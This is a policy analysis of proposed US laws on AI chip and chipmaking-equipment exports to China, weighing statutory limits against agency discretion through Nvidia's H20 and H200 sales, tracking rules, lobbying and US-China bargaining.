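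The larger uncertainty is how many chips are already in China. The letter defines China's total as domestic production plus chips sold into the country, and it doesn't mention smuggled ones. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through the end of 2025 is equivalent to 4.6 to 25.3 billion TPP. The low end would leave room under the cap for about 1.1 million legal chips, while the high end would use up the whole cap. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat because it sets several years of smuggling against one year of American deployments, but counting older chips on both sides would require more guesses.

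The chip limit also depends on the measure used, because the best Chinese chip by one measure may not be the best by another. Huawei's 910C has a higher TPP than the 950DT it plans to ship in late 2026 (12,500 against 8,000) but slower memory (3.2 terabytes per second against 4.0). If the 950DT replaced the 910C as the benchmark, the TPP limit would fall by more than a third while the memory limit rose by a quarter. If a chip had to meet every limit, the 910C benchmark would exclude even the H20, which has less than a fifth of the 910C's TPP but 25 percent faster memory.

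Under the proposal, the intelligence agencies would produce a yearly "medium- or high-confidence" assessment of Chinese output. That is probably the best arrangement available, since Huawei has no reason to publish honest production figures and American chipmakers have an interest in the answer. But the letter doesn't specify what BIS should do if the agencies have only low confidence, or how many chips count as a "commercially relevant scale". It is also unclear whether a Huawei chip with Korean memory counts as Chinese.

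A higher estimate of the quality of Chinese chips would raise the chip limit, but a higher estimate of their number would leave less room under the cap. An official who wanted to allow more sales would therefore have to claim that China makes excellent chips in small numbers, rather than exaggerate both. Many analysts believe something close to that.

The letter asked for a BIS policy rather than a law, so BIS could have adopted the idea and later dropped it. BIS took a different approach in its January 2026 rule. The rule sets a TPP ceiling of 21,000, which is 68 percent above the 910C's TPP and not a small margin, and lets an exporter send China up to half of what it ships to American customers.

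If Congress wrote the formula into law, it would also have to decide what happens when an assessment is late. Keeping last year's limit would be the cautious choice while Chinese chips are improving.

### Tracking chips by a method Commerce chooses

The Chip Security Act would require sellers to be able to show that their chips have not ended up in China or another prohibited destination. Congress would leave the method to Commerce. In the amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, the options include:

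- inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually an American one, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them
- location checks by software

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a server whose position is known. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is no more than 1,500 kilometers, so the chip is within 750 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delays.

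Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report on possible methods, 270 days to publish a proposed rule and a year to issue the final one. It would have to seek public comment first, which BIS has not done for its main chip controls. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

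This division of labor is sensible, since members of Congress are poorly placed to choose between software checks and inspections, and the right choice may change. But the wording lets Commerce do very little. The version that a House committee passed in March required a tracking method "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires one only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report. If Commerce recommended only a yearly statement from the data center's owner, the law would require nothing more.

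The June text also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A better location check invented six months later would have to wait for a separate upgrade procedure. Commerce has up to two years from enactment to finish its first review of possible upgrades, and may require them within two years of finishing it. BIS could presumably move faster under its general powers, but the enactment-date limit could go out of date just as a performance threshold does.

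*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds the deadlines far too long and objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Rehman has no legal background and describes the critique as not deeply researched, but the point about inspections is right, because a buyer who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive or borrow some to replace missing ones. Commerce could fix this in its rule, since "periodic" doesn't require it to announce the dates.

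Commerce could also waive the requirements after consulting State, Defense and Energy. It would have to find that the requirements put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. These conditions are hard to meet while Huawei makes so few chips.

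The December version, as Faisal describes it, would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring. A few days before the negotiators released their text, Nvidia announced that it would make smaller cloud companies outside the United States adopt software that can track its processors for government audits.

### A deadline with a fallback

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which largely determine when China will be able to do without American chips. American controls alone leave a gap because ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell some of the most important machines. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, Chinese chipmakers have bought hundreds of older lithography machines from suppliers in allied countries and use them to make advanced chips.

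The original bill fixed many of the controls in statute. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes a ban on exporting certain lithography machines to anywhere in China, restrictions on five named Chinese firms, and a 150-day deadline for allies to adopt equivalent controls. The sponsors had already removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool before any floor vote.

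The June House amendment relies more on a procedure. Within 90 days, BIS and the State Department would identify the equipment and Chinese factories that matter most. (The bill as introduced allowed 60.) They would also start negotiating with allies at once. By day 240 they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls, or list the countries that had not. Without the certification, Commerce "shall" extend American controls to those countries' exports, for example by restricting the American components inside their machines.

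Commerce could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. If the president signed the June text on 1 January 2027, the deadline would be 29 August, or 28 October with the full extension. Faisal reports that the December version returns to 150 days, which would move the deadline to 31 May.

The fallback is the most useful part of the design, because an ally can no longer expect to keep the status quo by stalling. Commerce could lift the American controls for a country that adopted similar ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own controls.

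But the fallback is not automatic, because Commerce still has to write the regulations. Officials who want to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could also certify that weaker Dutch controls have "the same practical effect". The June text also includes an odd rule of interpretation, under which nothing in the section directs the agency heads to impose unilateral controls where allied controls lack the same practical effect as American ones. The drafters probably wanted to protect American toolmakers from restrictions that their competitors escape. Read literally, though, the rule could excuse the agencies from acting in the situation the fallback is meant for.

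The June text is also the only one of these bills with a true expiry date, five years after enactment. After that, BIS would keep its power under ECRA, and its existing rules on the equipment would stay in force until it changed them. But the law would no longer require BIS to control the equipment, so a later administration could drop the controls without asking Congress.

The negotiators softened the bill further. An earlier version prohibited ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the company would now be able to service them with American permission. FDD Action had argued that cutting off service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Whether that happened would now depend on how BIS handled the applications. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would still ban the use of American technology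 in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

### Wider powers, better information and more staff

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access under ECRA. It sets no performance threshold, no limit on how much computing a customer may rent and no deadline. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law.

The act would still matter, because BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers regulates chips that go abroad. When a Chinese company rents computing from a data center in Virginia, no chip leaves the country, so the rule doesn't apply. If the December defense bill orders Commerce to license remote access, as reported, that would imply Commerce has the power to do so, and the separate act might become unnecessary for AI chips.

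Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced a bill on the same problem in June 2026. It would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign customers were using American data centers to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The bill had no title or number at the end of June. It would mainly give the government information that BIS now lacks, which would help whether Congress or BIS set the limits. It seems to mark a change of emphasis for Moolenaar, whose 2025 letter favored renting chips to China up to the moving threshold, with checks on customers and a record of each job.

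The BIS STRENGTH Act would give BIS 25 technical experts without changing its legal powers. If BIS was slow to respond to Nvidia's redesigned chips partly because too few people were studying them, these experts could help more than additional legal authority would. They couldn't help if the White House didn't want to act. Published accounts of the December defense bill don't list the act among its chip measures.

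### What happens if the agency does nothing

The table uses the June texts for the Chip Security and MATCH Acts, since the negotiators changed at least some terms in December.

| Proposal | Who can tighten | Who can loosen, and when | If the agency does nothing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act | BIS, within days | Commerce with a committee majority, after 30 months | The ban stays | In Senate committee |
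| Moving threshold | BIS, after each yearly assessment | BIS, after each yearly assessment | Not settled | Letter only; BIS chose another limit |
| Chip Security Act | Commerce; first rule due within a year | Commerce, by choosing a weaker method, or by waiver after 30 days' notice | No tracking requirement | In the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Commerce; rules due in 240 days, or 300 with an extension | Commerce and State, once an ally adopts matching controls; freely after five years | No new controls, although the law requires them | In the defense bill, softened |
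| Remote Access Security Act | BIS, within days | BIS, within days | Nothing changes | Passed the House |
| BIS STRENGTH Act | BIS, as now | BIS, as now | Nothing changes, apart from the new staff | Not listed among the defense bill's chip measures |

The SAFE Chips Act would work best under a reluctant agency because it mostly relies on licenses that BIS already requires. If BIS ignores an application, the exporter can't legally ship. The Chip Security and MATCH Acts depend on new rules, and until Commerce writes them, exporters can keep shipping the chips and machines as before. Both June texts also carry over ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review, so if Commerce missed a deadline, an outside group would have little chance of getting a court to enforce it.

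Congress could press the administration to finish the tracking rule by forbidding BIS to license any covered chip for China until the rule was in force. The April and June OVERWATCH texts similarly ban covered sales until Commerce submits its strategy. Such a ban would work only on an administration that wants the sales, and exporters would lose business because of the government's delay. It would also do little about smuggling through countries where BIS requires no license, unless Congress stopped those shipments too. Buyers in allied countries would then be cut off because Commerce had failed to write a rule.

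## What certainty is worth to chipmakers and their customers

Chipmakers and their customers often say they want certainty, but they can mean at least three things. They may want clear rules, so that a seller can tell whether a chip needs a license. They may want durable rules that will probably still apply when the chip ships. Or they may want permission to make the sale at all. A clear, durable statute can still forbid a sale, and a lenient agency can allow one under a rule that might change next month.

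| Rule for sales to China | Clarity | Durability | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's thresholds, for the H20 until April 2025 | High | Low | Yes |
| BIS's case-by-case review, for the H200 since January 2026 | Moderate | Low | For some buyers |
| Ban on restricted chips in the April and June OVERWATCH texts | High for most chips | High | No |

For Nvidia, permission has been worth more than clarity and durability together.

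### What Nvidia lost on the H20

Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. Those sales came before 9 April, when the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a license. The company could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next. It also took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, without which its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, would have been 71.3 percent instead of 61.0.

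Nvidia lost $10.5 billion in sales because it lost permission to export, and a clear, permanent ban would have had the same effect. Only the $4.5 billion charge resulted from the lack of warning. If Nvidia had known a year earlier that the rule would change, it would have stopped ordering parts for a chip it had designed mainly for China. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its own China chip, the MI308, for the same reason.

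Even so, Nvidia did better under the unstable rule than it would have under a stable ban. Epoch AI's figures imply about $18 billion of H20 sales through September 2025. Even if only half of that was gross profit, Nvidia earned about twice what it wrote off. This helps explain why Nvidia, which lost the most from a sudden BIS decision, has lobbied against letting Congress set the rule in statute.

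The day after Nvidia disclosed the license requirement, its shares fell by about 7 percent, while the Nasdaq index fell by about 3 percent. Nvidia's additional decline was worth roughly $100 billion, many times the write-off, so shareholders presumably feared losing the Chinese market for years. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only one day's trading in the middle of a tariff dispute.

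### Licenses that produced few sales

Regaining permission to sell the H20 was worth much less than Nvidia had hoped. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia eventually earned about $60 million under the licenses, roughly 1 percent of the $5 billion.

The H200 did better, but sales started slowly. Nvidia had earned no revenue from its H200 licenses by late May 2026. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Kress, who was briefly running the company, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. She gave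 no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ya Libnan.

At an assumed price of around $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. BIS had approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD.

Beijing caused much of the gap by withholding approval for large-scale imports. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each. In early November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales to China. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate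 is too high.

An American statute can't reduce the risk that comes from Chinese regulators. A company selling to China needs permission from both governments, and the Chinese government publishes less. Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress that the company had accepted "non-public" conditions from Chinese regulators to get an important deal approved, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026).

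Nvidia has dealt with the uncertainty by assuming that it will sell no data center computing chips to China at all. It has made that assumption in its revenue outlook for four quarters in a row:

| Quarter ending | Outlook, assuming no such sales ($ billion) | Actual revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| July 2026 | 91.0 | 96.2 |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 |
| January 2027 | 130.0 | Not yet reported |

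Nvidia beat its outlook each time, and sales to China accounted for less than a third of the difference in the October quarter. Those sales were 2 percent of revenue, compared with about 10 percent for the H20 chip in early 2025. A predictable Chinese market is worth less to Nvidia than it used to be, as long as customers elsewhere buy nearly everything it can make. That could change quickly if demand from American cloud companies fell.

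Nvidia is still willing to make large commitments in general. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company can risk that much on chips that any customer might buy, but few buyers outside China wanted the H20.

### Why a company might wait

A company that can't recover the money it spends on a project has a reason to delay even a profitable one. Suppose a designer is considering a chip for China that would be legal today. Development would cost $400 million. If the chip were still legal when it was ready, it would earn $900 million, before subtracting the development cost. If BIS had restricted it by then, it would earn nothing, because it would be too slow for buyers elsewhere. The company puts the chance of a restriction at 40 percent.

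Start now: 0.6 × 900 − 400 = $140 million

That looks worth doing. But suppose BIS has announced that it will review the rule within a year. The company could wait for the result and develop the chip only if it is favorable. Starting late would cost the company $100 million in sales.

Wait a year: 0.6 × (800 − 400) = $240 million

Waiting is worth $100 million more, because the company avoids spending $400 million in the cases where the rule changes. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. In general, starting now is better only if

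(1 − p) × D > p × C

where p is the chance of a restriction, D is the profit lost by delay and C is the development cost. With these numbers, p has to be below 20 percent. The chip would be profitable on average at any risk up to about 56 percent, so between 20 and 56 percent the company puts off a project that it expects to make money.

The example leaves out interest, and $400 million is a modest sum for a company like Nvidia, which spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia (2026)). The example also counts only development costs as at risk. Nvidia's charge on the H20 was for stock and parts, so a company's potential loss can keep growing until the rule changes.

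The more important assumption is that the review settles whether BIS will restrict the chip. If BIS could restrict it at any time, before or after the review, the company would learn very little by waiting a year, and it would either accept the risk or drop the project. Companies have the most reason to wait when they know the date of a government decision. A temporary statute creates such a date, so it could also cause delays. If the ban in the December bill can end after 18 months, companies will have good reason to postpone some decisions about China until mid-2028.

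The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's competitors. A Chinese company that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips also spends money it can't recover, and some of the work would be wasted if Nvidia returned to the market. A lasting American ban removes that risk for Huawei's customers and investors. An unpredictable policy leaves some of it in place, although it also gives Chinese buyers a reason not to depend on Nvidia.

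### A rule fixed for 24 months

How much a company gains from a fixed rule depends on how long its chip takes to develop. A new data center chip typically takes around three years from the start of design to volume sales. Adapting an existing chip takes much less time. Nvidia was selling the A800, an adapted chip, within about three months of the first restrictions.

Suppose BIS has a 30 percent chance each year of restricting a particular chip. The table shows the chance that the chip is still legal to export in two cases: BIS can act at any time, or the rule is fixed for the first 24 months.

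| Months after the company starts | BIS may act at any time | Fixed for 24 months, then BIS may act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70% | 100% |
| 24 | 49% | 100% |
| 36 | 34% | 70% |
| 48 | 24% | 49% |

Thirty percent is probably generous to BIS, given that the A800 stayed legal for about a year and the H20 for about 17 months.

Under the two-year fixed rule, an adapted chip that is ready after six months would be guaranteed to stay legal for 18 months, perhaps long enough to recover its cost. A chip that takes three years would arrive a year after the guarantee ended. Its chance of being legal on arrival would rise from 34 to 70 percent, but only if officials didn't make the changes they had postponed once the two years were up. If they did, the chance would still be 34 percent.

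A company that starts work on a three-year chip halfway through the fixed period gets even less protection. It has one protected year and two exposed ones before the chip is ready, which gives a 49 percent chance.

This helps an exporter only if the statute limits BIS's power to tighten controls as well as its power to loosen them. A statutory floor limits only loosening, so companies would know which sales to China are banned but have very little certainty about which are allowed. The April and June OVERWATCH texts, for example, would let BIS keep restricting chips below the statutory thresholds by letter, so they would have given Nvidia no more protection for the H20 in April 2025 than it had under BIS's own rules.

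Congress could provide the second sort through a safe harbor, such as a guarantee that a chip BIS has classified as needing no license will keep that status for 24 months. Exporters would like this, but it would have kept the H20 on sale after the government decided the chip was dangerous. Some unpredictability may also help security. If designers expect BIS to restrict any chip built just under a threshold, fewer of them will spend $400 million on one.

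### What studies have measured

Most claims about the damage from uncertain export controls are arguments or estimates by companies with a stake in the rules. Matteo Crosignani and three coauthors came closer to measuring the damage in a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found that American suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value after the government put export controls on their Chinese customers. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. These losses came mostly from losing permission to sell to those customers. But the suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, which looks like a reaction to controls the government might impose next.

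Tariffs offer a cleaner test of the value of durable policy. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States charged it low tariffs but could have raised them in any year. The United States then made the low tariffs permanent, which removed the threat of an increase but hardly changed the rates. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that removing the threat explained more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

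Lasting rules can therefore be very valuable to exporters, and Congress can provide them by statute. However, Chinese exporters got lasting permission to trade in 2001, while the chip bills would mostly impose lasting bans on American exporters.

### Who wants which kind of certainty

Nvidia mainly wants permission to sell chips to China, which would benefit the company, and its executives argue that it would benefit the United States too. In April 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In 2025 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

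Nvidia's tone has become more careful. The company created a board committee on export controls in November 2026, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). The company expanded its export control program at the end of that month, Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* just before Huang testified to Congress.

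AMD says less in public than Nvidia but has much the same interest, since BIS's January ceiling is just above its MI325X. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill.

The large cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips, so they gain when it sells fewer to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) told investors to expect capital spending by the five biggest cloud companies of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, and said Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia chips by mid-2028.

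Abroad, these companies want permission as much as Nvidia does. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained about the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip supplies to most countries. He wrote that customers in places such as Poland, India and Switzerland had begun to worry about getting enough American technology and might turn to China. Two European commissioners had already objected to limits on the European Union's purchases of American chips. Both complaints were about a BIS rule that companies never had to follow, so announcing a rule can hurt a supplier's reputation even if the agency later abandons it.

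The exemption for trusted American companies is probably the most valuable clause in the June OVERWATCH text for cloud companies, because it would give them lasting permission to export chips.

AI developers are divided over how the controls should work. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the government keep a tiered system but let more countries buy freely. Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule a month later and asked for tighter limits in places and more money for enforcement. Both companies benefit from strict limits on China because they compete with Chinese labs that are short of chips. Looser rules for friendly countries would also help OpenAI build the data centers it plans abroad, including one in Abu Dhabi.

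Among the trade associations, TechNet, which represents technology companies, makes the fullest case for leaving the rules to BIS. Its AI policy lead, O'Bagy, argues that BIS already has enough authority but needs money, technical experts and better enforcement tools. She warns that location tracking could make American chips more expensive and less private. She adds that making cloud companies verify who uses their chips and where would create legal uncertainty and hamper services to allies. She treats the OVERWATCH Act as a measure on remote access. That description fits the December version, as reported, fairly well, but it fits the April and June texts poorly.

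More staff at BIS would probably make the rules clearer, because exporters would get faster and better answers. It would do less to keep the rules stable, since the biggest reversals on the H20 and the H200 followed White House decisions. TechNet's position also suits companies that expect the present administration to be lenient. They might prefer a statute if they expected a stricter president.

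In January 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, complained that the government had rushed out the AI Diffusion Rule days before a change of president, without meaningful input from industry. Congress would not necessarily do better. Companies had months to comment on earlier versions of the chip measures, but only days to find out which thresholds and transition terms had survived in the December defense bill.

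### The shock of a new statute

A law that eventually makes the rules stable can still disrupt business when it takes effect. All $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter depended on licenses that the April and June texts would cancel. Nvidia has since stopped shipping, but a Chinese firm with 10,000 H200s would presumably need a new license to replace any chips that failed. BIS would have to refuse that license while the temporary ban lasted.

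The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be a bigger problem, because the texts make no exception for goods in transit. A seller could perhaps sell them in another country, since the H200 is a standard product, but probably for less than the Chinese buyer had agreed to pay. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers was more lenient toward existing business, giving operators 90 days to apply for a license.

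A statute may also be less clear than its supporters expect. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* criticized an earlier bill, on exports of AI systems, for covering products based on their "technical similarity" to dangerous ones. It argued that companies would face higher costs and long waits while several agencies decided what the words meant. The paper relied on a reading of the bill rather than data, but the OVERWATCH texts are open to the same objection because they cover chips "substantially similar" to those on BIS's list.

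An agency's clearest advantage is that it can correct mistakes faster. Suppose a drafting error bars a harmless product that earns $50 million a month. BIS corrected its entry for AI chips in about four weeks in early 2025, and at that speed the error would cost the seller about $50 million. If Congress took a year to fix it in the next annual defense act, the cost would be about $600 million. Congress could also take much longer, as it did with satellite makers, who waited fourteen years for their correction.

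Congress could avoid most of these costs by adding a few lines to the statute. It could keep existing licenses valid for, say, 180 days, but only up to the quantities they already name, so that Chinese buyers couldn't use the time to stockpile more. It could also let BIS correct clerical errors, but not change a threshold, after notifying the two committees. Neither clause would weaken the ban on the most advanced chips, and companies with outstanding orders would at least know when they had to stop shipping.

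## Who is better placed to judge the security risk and bargain with China

The White House's main objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act is about who conducts foreign policy. In January 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, shared a social media post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority, and added "Correct." A White House ally asked Axios (2026) whether it made sense to take foreign policy away from Trump and give it to "whichever party is in control of Congress". Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

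### What the executive branch knows

BIS receives every license application, can send inspectors to a buyer's data center, and can ask the intelligence agencies who really owns the buyer. Members of Congress see some of this information if they request it, usually after BIS has decided. Even Khawam, who defends Congress's power to ban exports, accepts that the executive branch is better suited to urgent, detailed decisions. That seems right for deciding whether a particular company in Singapore is a front.

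But good information doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It requested records from Nvidia in May 2025, and in June American and Singaporean officials inspected the site and interviewed the chief executive. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said his department, State and Defense had urged Commerce for months to blacklist the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

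Commerce may have had decent reasons to wait, since blacklisting a company warns it that investigators are interested, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the case. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, thinks Commerce should have acted when the investigation began.

The committee that runs the blacklist can add a company by majority vote. State, Defense and Treasury would have had three of the five votes if Treasury took part, so presumably they never forced a vote or someone more senior had settled the matter. That is a slightly bad sign for the update clause in the April and June OVERWATCH texts, which also relies on a majority vote among departments. But that clause uses the vote to block changes, and blocking a change is easier than forcing one.

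David Feith, a former National Security Council official, made a fuller case against trusting the executive branch's judgment when he testified for the bill in June 2026 (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). He agreed with the administration's stated policy of keeping the most advanced chips from China but argued that the administration had not carried it out. He cited the reversals on the H20 and the H200 and a blacklist on course for its fewest additions in a decade. He wanted Congress to write the chip limits into law and make Commerce certify sensitive sales.

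How much Congress needs to know depends on what it is deciding. To set a ceiling, it mainly needs to know how far behind China is, and outsiders publish usable estimates. Feith cited one from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300s and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent as much. Classified information might narrow that range but probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Identifying front companies requires more knowledge, because the names change constantly and the evidence is often secret.

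The argument from knowledge is therefore strong against Congress choosing buyers, but fairly weak against it setting a ceiling for a few years. The argument also supports procedures that bring specialists' disagreements into the open, such as the dissent that the April and June texts would allow the Director of National Intelligence. Anyone who sincerely holds this view should hold it under any president. Feith comes closer to that than most, since he worked for Trump and now wants Congress to restrain Trump's Commerce Department.

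### Secret licenses and a 4,000-page bill

Representative Brian Mast based his case for the bill on accountability. He wanted Congress to oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). Voters can't judge a confidential licensing decision, but a statute at least leaves a record of who voted for it. In January 2026 Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

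The final vote will be much less informative. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the defense bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages, the same week House negotiators released it. The bill also contains aviation safety rules and a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042. A member who votes for it can take credit for the chip limits or claim to have supported the bill for its other provisions. By contrast, anyone who disliked the January rule on the H200 knew that the president was responsible.

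Congress can hold officials to account without writing chip limits into law. In early December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat in line to oversee the department's funding, said he was prepared to withhold some of it. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce. The White House told Mollman that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

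But it took a scandal to produce this scrutiny. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days in November after revelations about an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the affair was beside the point and asked "why our government let him do that", meaning the chip sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Regular notice of licenses would let Congress ask that question without waiting for a scandal.

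Accountability is therefore mostly a reason to require a procedure rather than a fixed threshold. A threshold helps somewhat by giving the public a standard for judging officials, but it doesn't show who is buying chips that fall below it.

People seem to make this argument mainly when they dislike the policy. Democrats didn't pass a statutory chip limit while Biden's BIS was tightening controls by interim rule, and Mast introduced his bill the same month Trump announced the H200 sales. This pattern is a reason to prefer reporting duties that would apply to strict and lenient administrations alike, though it doesn't make either the Democrats or Mast wrong. For instance, Congress could require notice when BIS refuses a large sale as well as when it approves one.

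### Lobbying an agency, a president and a committee

A company that wants something from BIS deals with officials who know the subject and may be investigating the company's customers. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the BIS officials investigating Megaspeed. He later testified that he wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could help. Two House Democrats asked whether Nvidia had received confidential information about the case. A Commerce official said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and had told the investigators to proceed "strictly by the book". These events do not show that Nvidia changed the outcome, but the public did not learn of the contact until more than a year later.

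Lobbying a president can produce much larger changes, since there is only one person to persuade. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Huang had convinced key officials that it was good for an American company to serve the Chinese market. Trump approved the H200 sales the next month. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Trump called him twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. A career official at BIS would need some courage to recommend against a license for a company with that kind of access.

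Congress is also open to lobbying. The White House supported Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, in part by calling lawmakers, including the House majority leader. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the OVERWATCH Act within two days in strikingly similar words. Two of the posts had the same typo in "AI", a lowercase L in place of the I. Nobody has established who organized the campaign, and the committee passed the bill anyway.

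Larger industry groups have had mixed results. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led other groups in a letter asking Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the groups argued that even an impression of growing government control over American technology would put off foreign customers. The act went into the bill anyway. The Dutch government, which objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, got at least part of what it wanted when negotiators softened the servicing ban.

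The branches differ mainly in whom a lobbyist has to persuade. A lobbyist can often block a bill by persuading one person. By Faisal's account, Senator Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three chip measures needed, so he alone might have blocked them. Once a ban is law, a company that wants it removed has to persuade both chambers and usually the president. Under delegation, persuading the president can be enough, and BIS can publish the new rule in five weeks.

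This is probably the best institutional argument for a fixed threshold. But the same obstacles can keep a mistaken ban in place, as satellite makers found. A fixed threshold also doesn't protect against lobbying for tighter controls, which AI developers and cloud companies may have commercial reasons to seek. To be consistent, Democrats who object to Huang's influence would need to object to that lobbying too.

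### What Trump and Xi exchanged

The argument for leaving the president free to bargain is that China controls things the United States needs, above all the rare earth magnets used in cars and weapons, and that American technology is one of the few things Beijing wants enough to trade for them. In September 2025 the administration worried that the GAIN AI Act would conflict with its recent chip sale deals with China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

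The record of 2025 shows that export controls were part of the trading:

| Date | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025, after talks in London | Lifted limits on chip design software; agreed to license the H20 | Faster licenses for rare earth magnets |
| 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi in Busan | Suspended the blacklist's Affiliates Rule for a year; cut one set of tariffs from 20 to 10 percent | Suspended its newest rare earth controls for a year; promised to buy soybeans |
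| December 2025 | Agreed to license the H200 | No concession named in Trump's announcement |

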